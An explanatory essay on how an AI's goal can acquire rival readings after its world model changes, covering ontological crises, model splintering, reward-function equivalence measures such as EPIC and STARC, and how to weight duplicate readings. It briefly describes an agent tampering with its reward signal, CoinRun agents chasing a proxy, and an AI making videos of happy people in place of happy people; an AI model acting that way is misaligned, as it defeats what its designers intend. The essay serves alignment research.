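# How to Tell Apart and Count Rival Interpretations of an AI's Goal

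## What does it mean for an AI's goal to have several readings?

An AI system that acts on a goal needs a world model and a utility function. The world model describes the system's surroundings as a set of states and entities, which the system uses to predict what will happen and what its own actions will do. The utility function gives each state a number that measures how good the state is for the goal. For a chess program, the states are board positions, and a simple utility function gives 1 to a won position, 0 to a lost one and ½ to a draw.

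Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a utility of 4.3 has meaning only as part of an ordering of outcomes, so two utility functions with quite different numbers can represent the same goal. They also stress that a goal guides behaviour only in combination with knowledge about the world. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury will start to stretch after learning that stretching helps, even though the goal hasn't changed.

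A harder case arises when new knowledge changes the terms in which the goal was stated. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent with a classical model of physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined in terms of how atoms move. The agent then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The old utility function still exists, but it has nothing to apply to. De Blanc calls this an "ontological crisis", in which a change of world model (an "ontology") leaves a goal without a defined meaning.

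A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's raw inputs, for instance as "maximise the signal on the reward channel", because the set of possible input sequences stays the same whatever the agent believes about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. The signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may find it easier to tamper with the signal than to do what they want. The old goal therefore has to be translated into the new world model. In what follows, a reading is one candidate translation, meaning a utility function over the new world model that has some claim to express what the old utility function meant.

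### Translating a goal through a map

De Blanc's method works on models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Another table, A, gives the probability of each sensor signal in each state. The agent's old utility function U rates states of its old model, O₀, but the agent needs ratings for states of its new model, O₁.

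The method looks for a map φ that runs from the new model back to the old. The direction may seem the wrong way round, but the agent will find itself in new-model states and has to work out which old state each of them corresponds to. The map can hedge: it may match a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. Once φ is in hand, the translation is a weighted average:

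U′(new state) = sum over old states of φ(old state, given the new state) × U(old state)

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. φ should match the models exactly if their structures are identical, and almost exactly if their structures are nearly identical.

To turn this into a calculation, de Blanc adds a second map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones (it need not be a true inverse) and tests the pair by a round trip. Take a new state, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back. The result should agree with what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold for the trip in the other direction, and the two models should also agree, after translation, on what the sensors will show. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard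 measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, puts a number on each mismatch. The method picks the φ and φ⁻¹ that make the total as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

De Blanc tried this on a toy agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers that there are five. To map the new cells to the old ones, de Blanc ran a simple search program ten times, each time starting from a random map and making small improvements. The runs got stuck at several different maps, and de Blanc kept the best one. In that map, the two ends match the old ends, the second cell matches the old second, the fourth matches the old third, and the new middle cell is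 split almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated utility function gives the right end 1 and every other cell 0, which is surely what the designer wanted.

Even here there is a rival reading. De Blanc allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that the agent might aim to stand one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than it thought. That cell is the fourth from the left, which matches the old goal if one counts from the left-hand wall.

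The corridor also shows that the number of maps can differ from the number of readings. If the goal is to stand at the right end, it doesn't matter how φ maps the middle cells. Every map that sends the new right end, and nothing else, to the old right end yields the same utility function, so a search could return a dozen distinct maps but only one reading. If the goal were to stand in the second cell, the middle cells would matter. De Blanc's best map would then give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the new middle cell about 0.5. One could count that as a single reading, or as two readings ("the second cell" and "either of the cells that the old second cell covered") that the map has already averaged.

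De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc, designed for one class of models, too slow for large ones, and intended as a starting point. The obstacle that matters here is that several maps can tie for best, which a faster search would not change.

### Why several maps can fit equally well

Two readings of a goal can tie even when the agent's model has only two states. Suppose an agent believes that a sealed box holds a coin, which lies heads or tails. Its only action is to press a button that turns the coin over, and its sensor gives the same signal either way. Its goal is heads, so U(heads) = 1 and U(tails) = 0. The agent then learns that the box actually holds a small magnet that points north or south, and that the button reverses it.

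One map sends north to heads and south to tails. If the agent starts at north, the button turns heads into tails, which maps back to south, as the new model predicts. The opposite map sends north to tails and south to heads. The button then turns tails into heads, which also maps back to south. The sensor terms are zero for both maps because the signal never varies. Both maps therefore have a total mismatch of exactly zero, and no other map does, but they give the agent opposite goals. The names of the states can't be used to choose between them because the method ignores names by design. In the corridor, the agent's sensors and actions broke this kind of tie because the left end looks different from the right and stepping left differs from stepping right.

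Averaging the two maps does not help. An even average gives north and south a utility of ½ each, so the agent is indifferent to which way the magnet points. If someone enters one of the maps twice by mistake, the average gives one direction ⅔ and the other ⅓, and the agent prefers the first only because of the duplicate entry.

How often should one expect ties like this outside toy examples? The philosopher W. V. Quine made famous the worry that two models can agree on every prediction and still differ completely inside. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from that worry but note how well translation works in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and different neural networks seem largely to arrive at common internal representations. They then prove when translation is guaranteed. Their subject is the latent variable, a quantity that a model uses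 to explain its observations without observing it directly. Such a variable counts as "natural" over a set of observations if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once the variable is known, the observations carry no further information about one another.
- Redundancy: each observation on its own is enough to work out the variable.

Suppose that an old model and a new model make the same predictions about a pair of observations, and that the latent variables of each model satisfy mediation. Then the old model's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the new model's variables, whatever those are, if and only if the old variable is natural. An approximate version of the theorem holds when the conditions are only approximately true.

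Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any large enough chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once you know the temperature, the details of one chunk give no further information about those of another. This helps the agent from classical physics, provided that its goal is about temperature itself and not the atoms. The coin in the box fails the redundancy condition completely, since no observation reveals which way it lies. Most goals that people care about probably fall between the gas and the coin. Wentworth and Lorell note that for some sets of observations no natural latent variable exists.

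### When a concept comes apart

Ties between perfectly symmetric maps are a clean but rather artificial source of rival readings. Rival readings also arise, less neatly, because everyday concepts combine features that happen to occur together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the stopping of the heart, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain reliably came with it. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for multiple killings. The paper uses the term "model splintering" for cases like this, where a change of model or of circumstances separates features that used to occur together.

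This ambiguity already occurs in trained systems. In the simple platform game CoinRun, the coin that earns the reward was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" fit the training record equally well. According to Franklin and colleagues, when testers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right.

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of that primer, formally defines splintering in *technical model refinement formalism*. A new model refines an old one if a map q carries some of the new model's situations onto all of the old model's situations, and the new model's predictions, carried back through q, are at least as good. A reward function rates situations much as a utility function does. A new reward function R* is a "refactoring" of the old R if R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every situation e that q covers. This works the same way as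 applying U through φ, except that q may cover only part of the new model. The old reward function doesn't determine the value of situations outside that part, so refactorings can differ there by any amount.

If every refactoring counted, the definition would be useless, because one could always invent a refactoring that treats a single new object as an exception. Armstrong therefore counts only "natural" refactorings, meaning those that are simple or that keep a concept which still makes sense. He says the change of model splinters the reward when there is no *unique* natural refactoring, which happens when the goal has no acceptable reading or more than one. Armstrong doesn't specify when two natural refactorings count as the same, but we need to know this to tell whether one is unique.

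### Happy humans and videos of happy humans

Another example of Armstrong's puts the trouble in its plainest form. The designers of an AI want it to make people happy, and they train it on videos of happy humans. In the training data a happy human and a video of one always come together. Once the AI's model treats them as separate things that it could produce separately, the goal has at least two readings:

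- R1: make humans happy.
- R2: make videos of happy humans.

When the designers can say what they meant, the AI should ask them. Armstrong also considers cases where they cannot. A concept such as liberty may have no single correct extension to a strange new world, however long the people who hold it think about it. For these cases, Armstrong suggests a cautious mix, in which the AI maximises log(R1) + log(R2).

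The logarithms make the AI cautious. If the AI has 100 units of resources and each reading's score equals the units devoted to it, the plain sum R1 + R2 is 100 for every possible division, so the AI might as well devote everything to videos. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms also maximizes the product R1 × R2, which is 2,500 for an even split, 900 for a split of 90 to 10, and zero if either reading gets nothing. The AI therefore makes many videos, as Armstrong concedes, but also many happy humans.

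Suppose the program that generates the candidates lists R2 twice, once for each of two video formats. The mix then has three terms instead of two and leans towards videos, although nobody has learned anything new about what the designers meant. R1 could be split in the same way, since "happy" could mean a feeling of contentment, a habit of smiling or a favourable answer on a questionnaire. A sensible programmer might merge the two video entries as obviously the same reading, but would then also have to decide whether to merge these three. Armstrong remarks that a real system would produce many more than two candidates, and that the simplest would fall into two rough groups, one about the video feed and one about the people in it. Describing the choice as one between R1 and R2 therefore already involves a decision about how to group the candidates.

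### Ways of combining the readings

An AI with a list of readings can act on it in several ways. It can pick the reading with the highest credence, that is, the highest probability of being the right one. It can rank the available plans under each reading and use a voting rule to choose the winner. It can maximise a weighted sum of the readings' utility functions. It can also simulate a bargain among the readings, choosing a plan that scores higher under every reading than the outcome if no agreement were reached. Armstrong's sum of logarithms is closely related to this method. The most defensive rule chooses the plan whose lowest score across the readings is as high as possible.

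All of these rules require a list of parties first, and hardly anyone has studied how to handle duplicates on that list when the parties are readings of a goal. Voting theorists have studied a similar question, what happens to an election when a near-copy of a candidate enters it, and bargaining theorists have studied whether a negotiator gains by sending several representatives. Applying their theorems to readings takes an argument, because a reading could be treated as a candidate, a voter or a bargainer. The problem is also harder for readings than for human voters, because the number of readings depends on how finely some person or program happened to write them down, whereas a town has a definite number of voters before anyone chooses a voting rule.

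## When are two readings the same reading?

Removing duplicates from a list of readings requires a test of sameness. There are several such tests, and they disagree even in a small case. For example, the AI whose designers wanted it to make people happy might have four plans: run a studio that animates happy faces, hold a festival and film the guests, open a clinic that treats depression, or do nothing. The studio saves every video in format A, while a third of the festival's videos are in format B. The table shows each plan's score under R1 (make humans happy), R2 (make videos of happy humans) and R2A (make videos of happy humans in format A).

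| Plan | R1 | R2 | R2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studio | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Festival | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Clinic | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### From the same program to the same best plan

Under the strictest test, two readings are the same only if they come from the same map or the same program. This test removes almost no duplicates. For example, if one program counts the videos from first to last and another counts them from last to first, the test treats them as two readings, though both are plainly R2.

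One could relax the criterion to "the same algorithm", but Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise relation captures that idea. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger, while modern textbooks divide and keep the remainder. Most mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm, but a programmer who needs speed has good reason to distinguish them. Blass and colleagues conclude that any useful notion of sameness depends on what one wants the algorithm for.

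A rule that combines readings usually needs only their scores, not how a program arrives at them, so the natural next test compares the utility functions themselves. Two utility functions express the same preferences, including preferences between gambles, exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A program that awards 3 points per video and a bonus of 7 therefore still expresses R2. By this test, R2A is a different reading from R2. A coin toss between the studio and doing nothing is worth 50 on average under both, but the festival is worth 60 under R2 and 40 under R2A, so it beats the coin toss only under R2.

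De Blanc's requirement that the names of states should not matter suggests a different test, which would merge two readings whenever a symmetry of the world model turns one into the other. A symmetry is a way of exchanging the model's states that leaves all its predictions intact. Suppose that formats A and B differ only in name. Exchanging them is then a symmetry, and it turns R2A into R2B (make videos in format B). The test would therefore merge these two readings, even though R2A favours the studio and R2B favours the festival, giving it 20 and everything else 0. The result is worse with the magnet from the previous section, because the symmetry exchanges north with south and the test merges two opposite goals.

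A symmetry justifies merging two readings only when no available plan favours one side. If the agent has no idea which way the magnet points, it gives each direction a probability of ½, both before and after it presses the button. Under both readings, pressing and not pressing are then equally good. Once the agent learns that the magnet points north, the readings conflict. The symmetry test doesn't fit neatly into an order of tests from strict to loose, because it can merge readings that every other test keeps apart.

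Comparing only how the readings rank the available plans is a looser test than comparing utility functions. R2 and R2A both rank the studio first and the festival second, with the clinic and doing nothing tied for last, so they count as the same reading. R1 ranks the clinic first, so it counts as a different one. The result for R2A assumes that the AI can't choose between plans at random. If it can choose any gamble among the outcomes, comparing rankings is equivalent to comparing utility functions up to a scale and a constant.

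Under the loosest test, two readings are the same if they have the same best plan. A reading that counts only studio-quality videos gives the studio 100 and everything else 0, so it has the same best plan as R2. But if the studio burns down, the festival is the best plan under R2, while all the remaining plans tie at 0 under the other reading. If the festival and doing nothing are the only plans, even R1 and R2 rank them the same way. The AI's training data was like this, since happy humans and videos of them always came together. A programmer who compared readings only on training situations would therefore count R1 and R2 as one reading, even though they are the two that the designers most need to tell apart.

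### Reward functions that lead to the same behaviour

So far each plan has been a single choice. For an AI that acts step by step, designers usually write the goal as a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value is the expected total reward from following it, with each step's reward multiplied by one more factor of γ than the step before. The discount γ is a number a little below 1.

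Two reward functions can look nothing alike and still rank every policy in the same order. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, build on a theorem of Skalse and Abate that gives the exact condition. In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if some combination of these changes turns one into the other:

- Positive scaling: multiply every reward by the same positive number.
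- Potential shaping: choose a number Φ(s) for each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward.
- S′-redistribution: change how the reward depends on the next state, but keep its average the same for each state and action.

Potential shaping works because the added rewards always cancel. Suppose γ = 0.9, the agent starts outside the studio, and Φ is 10 inside and 0 outside. The agent gains 9 for entering, loses 1 for each step it stays, and loses 10 for leaving. If it enters and then leaves on the next step, it collects 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If it stays forever, it collects 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 9 − 9 = 0.

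A camera that works half the time, at random, illustrates S′-redistribution. One reward function gives 1 for each video. Another gives ½ for each press of the record button, whether or not a video results. The average reward for pressing is ½ under both, so "make videos" and "press the button" count as the same goal as long as the agent can't affect the camera's reliability.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) had already worked out which changes to a reward function leave other things intact. Only S′-redistribution leaves the expected total reward after each possible first action (the "Q-function") unchanged. Preferences between gambles over whole histories stay the same under positive scaling, changes to the reward for steps that can never occur, and potential shaping in which every starting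 state has the same Φ. The set of best policies stays the same under far more changes, namely any that keep the same actions optimal in every state.

Data about someone's goal is good enough for a given use if all the reward functions it leaves open give the same answer in that use. By the same reasoning, two readings are interchangeable for a given rule if replacing one with the other never changes the plan that the rule picks. A vote on ranked plans uses only the rankings, but a weighted sum uses the actual numbers, so 3 × R2 counts three times as much as R2 unless the programmer first puts all readings on a common scale.

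Applying the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, requires knowing each utility function up to a scale and a constant, not just how it ranks the outcomes. In the earlier example of 100 units of resources, the product R1 × R2 was greatest for an even split between people and videos. Replacing R2 with its square root keeps the same ranking of all divisions of the resources, but the new product R1 × √R2 is greatest when people get two thirds.

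Interchangeable readings may still deserve more than one share of influence between them, as two people with identical opinions get two votes.

### Measuring the distance between readings

An exact test can't recognise near-duplicates, so researchers have also tried to measure how far apart two goals are. Subtracting one reward function from the other doesn't work. Skalse and colleagues note in the STARC paper that this measure puts R and 1,000 × R far apart, although they rank all policies the same way. It also puts 0.001 × R and −0.001 × R close together, although they rank policies in opposite orders.

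Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The first step removes any potential shaping by replacing R with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn at random from distributions that the user chooses. The second step takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a sample of possible steps, which the user also chooses, and converts it into a distance:

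EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated goals, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of √(0.02/2) = 0.1. The formula also gives roughly 0.1 for R2 and R2A when applied to the scores in the table, with the four plans weighted equally and no shaping to remove. The scores of R1 and R2 have a correlation of −0.39, so their distance is 0.83.

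A distance as small as 0.1 between two reward functions guarantees little. Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent follows the best policy for one reward function, its loss under the second is at most 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) times the distance, where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the second reward function and γ is the discount factor. K is at least 1, and is larger when the sample underrepresents steps that the agent will often take. Even with K = 1, a distance of 0.1 allows a loss of 1.6 times ‖R‖/(1 − γ), which is roughly 1.6 times the discounted total from earning a typical reward at every step forever.

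STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances with a tighter guarantee. The user picks a function c that removes both potential shaping and S′-redistribution, a measure of size n and a measure of distance m. Then:

STARC distance = m(s(R), s(R*)), where s(R) = c(R)/n(c(R))

One suitable c replaces R(s, a, s′) with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the possible next states S′, where V(s) is the reward that some fixed policy is expected to collect from state s onwards. Dividing by n then removes differences of scale. One can picture the goals as points on the surface of a sphere, with exact duplicates at the same point, except that a goal under which all policies are equally good is at the centre.

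Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike. They also prove that the worst loss from using the wrong reward function, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. Neither bound holds for EPIC, which can assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank policies identically in every environment.

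In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with the actual loss, compared with 0.856 for the STARC distance of the same form. In larger environments, users must estimate the distance from samples. When the team compared a reward function with a shaped copy of itself in a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance was about 0.90, although the true distance was 0. The estimated distance between the reward function and its exact negative was 1.71. The estimates still put the reward functions in the right order, which was enough for the team's purpose. But with this much noise, someone who wanted to merge all readings within 0.1 of each other could miss even an exact duplicate.

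### Do two world models share a concept?

EPIC and STARC compare goals within one world model. Comparing goals across an old model and a new one first requires knowing whether a concept in the old model has a counterpart in the new one. This matters because, as *Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains, people value latent variables in their world models, not low-level states of the universe. By Wentworth and Lorell's test, if the two models agree on the probabilities of some observations, and the old and new variables are both natural over those observations (that is, both satisfy mediation and redundancy), then each variable is a function of the other. The two variables then represent the same concept, and a goal stated in terms of the old variable has exactly one translation into the new.

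An example from the paper shows what happens when the conditions hold only approximately. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it 1,000 more times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. Once you have seen the second batch, your uncertainty about the first majority averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. So anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. The bias therefore nearly determines the majority, but the two are different concepts because the majority reveals little about the exact bias.

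This theorem may solve only part of the problem of rival readings. An agent usually changes its world model because the new one predicts better, so the two models disagree about some observations. The theorem can still apply to the observations that the old model predicted correctly. But in the discussion of their online post, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the result can fail when the models agree only approximately, although a variant of the theory avoids this. A reader of the post added that people often care about things that data from ordinary sensors falls far short of determining.

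Even temperature, the standard example of a natural latent variable, can mean two things to people. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong says that the old idea of hot and cold has two direct descendants, the quantity that physicists define and how hot a person feels. The theorem covers the first, but a designer who told an AI to keep a room warm may have meant the second.

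The test's result also depends on which observations are used. If happy humans and videos of happy humans always appear together, each is a function of the other, and the test counts them as one concept. It separates R1 from R2 only after the models include observations in which happy humans and the videos don't appear together.

### A chain of near-duplicates can join opposites

If A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A should be the same as C, but closeness doesn't carry over in this way. Blass and colleagues illustrate this with a program that has 63 yes-or-no questions arranged in a tree, where each answer determines the next question. One version asks only the six questions along its path. Another asks all 63 at the start and looks up the result in an enormous table. Intermediate versions ask the first k questions at the start and follow the tree from there. Raising k by one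 looks like a minor implementation change, yet the first and last versions look like different algorithms.

For readings, we can calculate how long such a chain has to be. The Pearson correlation of two lists of scores is the cosine of an angle between them, and an EPIC distance of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 11.5 degrees. Sixteen steps of that size cover the 180 degrees from a goal to its exact opposite. Ten are enough to get from R1 to R2, through readings such as "make humans happy, with a little credit for videos". A programmer who merged every pair of readings within 0.1 of each other could therefore end up counting R1 and R2 as one reading.

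One solution is to merge only exact duplicates. Gleave and colleagues prove that their exact equivalence between reward functions is transitive: if A is equivalent to B and B is equivalent to C, then A is equivalent to C. A series of merges therefore can't join two readings that aren't equivalent. But under this rule, even the slightest change to a copy makes it count as a new reading.

A better reply is to keep the distances and never turn them into a yes or no. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its main title with Blass and colleagues' paper, does this for programs. It replaces the relation "same algorithm" with a distance built from chains of changes that preserve what a program computes. EPIC and STARC distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Two EPIC steps of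 0.1 therefore lead at most 0.2 away. For sixteen steps the bound is 1.6, which rules nothing out because the distance never exceeds 1. Closeness fades gradually along the chain, and no one has to decide at which link a new reading begins. A rule could then use the distances directly, for example to compute weights. The question "how many readings are there?" would no longer have a whole number for an answer, but I think the approach is worth that loss.

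### Readings that agree today may part tomorrow

If the AI could also convert an archive of old footage into 100 videos of happy humans in format B, this fifth plan would score 100 under R2 and 0 under R2A. With all five plans weighted equally, the correlation between R2 and R2A would drop from 0.98 to 0.58 and the distance would rise from 0.10 to 0.46, even though neither reading has changed.

Gleave and colleagues give a simpler case. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent behaves perfectly while it can reach A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

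Skalse and colleagues prove in their 2022 paper that a change in how the environment responds to some actions can make equivalent reward functions differ by any amount. For any reward function and any such change, there is a second reward function that was equivalent to the first by S′-redistribution before the change but now gives the affected actions any average reward we choose. The faulty camera is a mild example. Once the agent learns to repair it, the goal "make videos" gives the agent a reason to do so, while "press the button" gives it no reason either way.

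One remedy is to compare readings over a broad range of situations, including some that can't arise yet. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to allow this, and they recommend a sample that covers all plausible steps. Someone still has to decide which steps are plausible and how much each one counts. A very broad sample also weakens the guarantee, because K grows, and it separates readings over differences that may never matter. The STARC team prefers to use the environment in which the agent will operate, which gives sharper answers as long as that environment doesn't change.

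The best reply is probably to keep every reading, merge duplicates only for the current decision, and compare the readings again when the options change. This loses no information, and it resembles voting theory, where clone sets also depend on the ballots. But if each party gets equal weight, R2 and R2A would count as one party before the archive becomes available and as two afterwards, so the case for videos would gain influence just because the AI had found some old footage. To prevent this, the two readings would need to share the weight they had as one.

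### A finer world model makes more readings

A world model with only one video format allows one version of R2. With two formats, A and B, there are three versions, which count videos in A, in B or in either. With ten formats there are 1,023, one for every non-empty selection of formats. A modeller can increase the number of readings just by describing videos in more detail.

Armstrong describes the same effect in the AXRP interview, using images that show one handwritten digit above another. In the training images the two digits always match, and the label is "zero" or "one". People see two features that could explain the label, the top digit and the bottom digit, but there are hundreds, since even the upper left curve of a zero could explain it. Armstrong argues that the AI's unlabelled data should determine which features matter. If it contains many images with a zero above a one, the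 useful distinction is between top and bottom. If it contains digits whose left and right halves don't match, other distinctions become useful.

Comparing utility functions also merges many of the 1,023 readings. If every plan saves its videos in the ten formats in the same proportions, each reading's score is a fixed multiple of the total number of videos. All the readings that count at least one format in use then differ from R2 only in scale, so they count as the same reading. If the proportions vary between plans, the readings rank the plans differently, and a programmer can't dismiss the difference as a matter of wording.

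This makes the number of readings depend on what the AI can do, so the number will tend to grow. Armstrong treats a gain in capability as a kind of change in the world model. An AI that learns to control each format separately gains plans about which the 1,023 readings disagree. No test of sameness can prevent this, because the new disagreements are real. But a designer can fix the combined influence of all the versions of R2 before the AI starts to divide them. A finer description then changes how those versions share that influence, but doesn't change the influence of R1.

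## Should a reading's weight come from counting or from credence?

The simplest way to weight a list of readings is to give every entry equal weight. If the list contains R1 (make humans happy) and R2 (make videos of happy humans), each gets ½. If the programmer replaces R2 with two entries, one for videos in format A and one for videos in format B, R1 drops to ⅓. If there are ten formats and the programmer replaces R2 with an entry for each of their 1,023 non-empty combinations, R1 drops to 1/1,024.

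A drop like this can change what the AI does. Suppose it maximises the weighted sum of the scores in the earlier table. With weights of ½ each for R1 and R2, it chooses the festival, which scores 60, against 50 each for the studio and the clinic. If the programmer adds R2A (videos in format A only) as a third entry and weights all three equally, the AI chooses the studio, which scores about 67, against 53 for the festival.

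The alternative is to weight each reading by its credence. If R2 has a credence of 0.5 and the programmer then separates R2A from it, their credences must add up to 0.5. If each gets 0.25, R1 still has 0.5, and the festival wins again, 55 to 50.

### Equal shares of what?

Equal weighting applies the principle of indifference, under which alternatives have equal probability if there is no known reason to favour one of them. Norton's *Problems for Probability* takes this wording from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who warned in 1921 that the rule can lead to contradictions. Keynes's simplest example is a book that you have not seen. You have no more reason to think its cover is red than not red, so red gets ½. The same reasoning gives ½ to black and ½ to blue, so the three probabilities add up to 3/2, more than the maximum of 1.

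A natural repair is to apply the principle only to the finest division of the possibilities. Two tossed coins can show no heads, one head or two, but these results don't each have probability ⅓, because one head can come about in two ways. Norton replies that the finer division works for tossed coins only because the physics of tossing makes the four results (HH, HT, TH and TT) equally likely. If a collector has laid out two rare coins in a display case, one probably shows heads and the other tails, so that visitors can see both sides. Similarly, the 1,023 selections of video formats reflect how a modeller describes files, and nothing about how the designers formed their goal makes them equally likely.

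Sometimes there is no finest division. Suppose the designers want videos of some minimum length between one and four minutes, but never said which. Spreading the weight evenly over the lengths gives ⅓ to readings with a minimum below two minutes. One could also describe the readings by how many videos of the minimum length fit into an hour of footage, which ranges from 15 to 60. Spreading the weight evenly over that number gives ⅔ to those below two minutes. Norton makes this point with the colour of the book, which one can describe by the light's wavelength or frequency.

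The most famous case is Joseph Bertrand's. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is ⅓ if one picks the chord's endpoints uniformly, ½ if one picks its distance from the centre uniformly, and ¼ if one picks its midpoint uniformly. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, finds exactly two ways to resolve the paradox. One is to argue that Bertrand ran several different problems together, and the other is to show that the problem, properly understood, has a single answer. For readings, the second approach would need some fact about the designers that picks out one way of dividing the list, and anyone who had such a fact could use it to set the weights directly.

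### Credence divides without loss

If two hypotheses can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. R2's probability of 0.5 can therefore be split into 0.25 for each of two versions, or into tiny amounts for a thousand versions, without changing R1's probability.

New evidence doesn't change this. Suppose the designers once turned down a cheap offer of animated happy faces, and that this was 80% likely if they meant R1 but 20% likely if they meant R2 or R2A. Bayes' rule multiplies the credences 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 by 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, then rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the programmer had never separated R2A from R2, R1 would still have ended up with 0.8, and R2 with 0.2.

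Additivity doesn't stop unnoticed duplicates from distorting the weights. If two entries both express R2, they are either both right or both wrong, so their probabilities don't add. A program that rates each entry separately might give 0.5 to R1 and 0.5 to each copy of R2. If it then divides by the total of 1.5, R1 is back at ⅓. To avoid this, someone has to assign credence to the whole family of R2 readings before dividing it among them.

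It also matters why the family got 0.5. If the reason was only that there seemed to be two families, the number still comes from the principle of indifference, applied to families instead of individual readings. A programmer who saw contentment, smiling and favourable survey answers as three families would then start from different numbers. Even when credences are well founded and carefully split, the outcomes of some bargaining and voting rules depend on the number of parties.

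### Where could the credences come from?

Past behaviour is the obvious source of credences, as with the animated faces, but readings usually become rivals because past behaviour fits them all. When two readings predict the same behaviour, observing it multiplies both credences by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, recall an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which a frog snaps at flies in a pond where small black dots are usually flies. No record of its snaps in that pond can settle whether it aims at flies or at black dots, because every snap fits both answers.

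Meta-preferences, which are preferences about how to interpret or revise one's own preferences, might help where behaviour doesn't. For instance, the designers may hold that when a thing differs from a recording of it, the thing is what matters. That favours R1, although no training video does. But meta-preferences are also stated in old terms and can have several readings themselves. If "the thing" is happiness, it could still be a feeling or a habit of smiling. A list of meta-preferences can also contain duplicates, just as a list of goals can.

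A description-length prior needs no evidence about the designers. It gives a reading a weight proportional to 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a variant of R2 that needs 10 more bits gets 1/1,024 of R2's weight. This seems to solve the duplication problem, because a few dozen such variants would add little weight.

But ten bits can encode 1,024 variants, which together weigh exactly as much as the parent. For example, ten bits are just enough to record whether each of ten video formats counts, though one of the resulting variants counts no videos and another is R2 again. If R1 and R2 started with equal weight, adding all the variants to the list cuts R1's share from ½ to ⅓, the same drop as under equal weighting with two formats.

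The programmer can prevent the drop by starting every program in the R2 family with the same n bits. A 0 after those bits means plain R2, and a 1 followed by ten more bits specifies a variant. Plain R2 then weighs 2^−(n+1). The 1,024 variants weigh 2^−(n+11) each, which also adds up to 2^−(n+1). The whole family therefore weighs 2^−n, the same as R2 would if the n bits were its entire program, so adding variants divides the family's weight without changing the total.

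The choice of programming language is harder to deal with. As Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Scheming AIs*, people often dismiss this problem because any such language can simulate any other, so switching languages changes every description length by at most a constant. Carlsmith is not sure that the constant is harmless. It would not be harmless here, because shortening a description by ten bits multiplies its weight by 1,024. If the language has a short command for opening a video file and nothing comparable for happiness, R2 starts with far more weight than R1.

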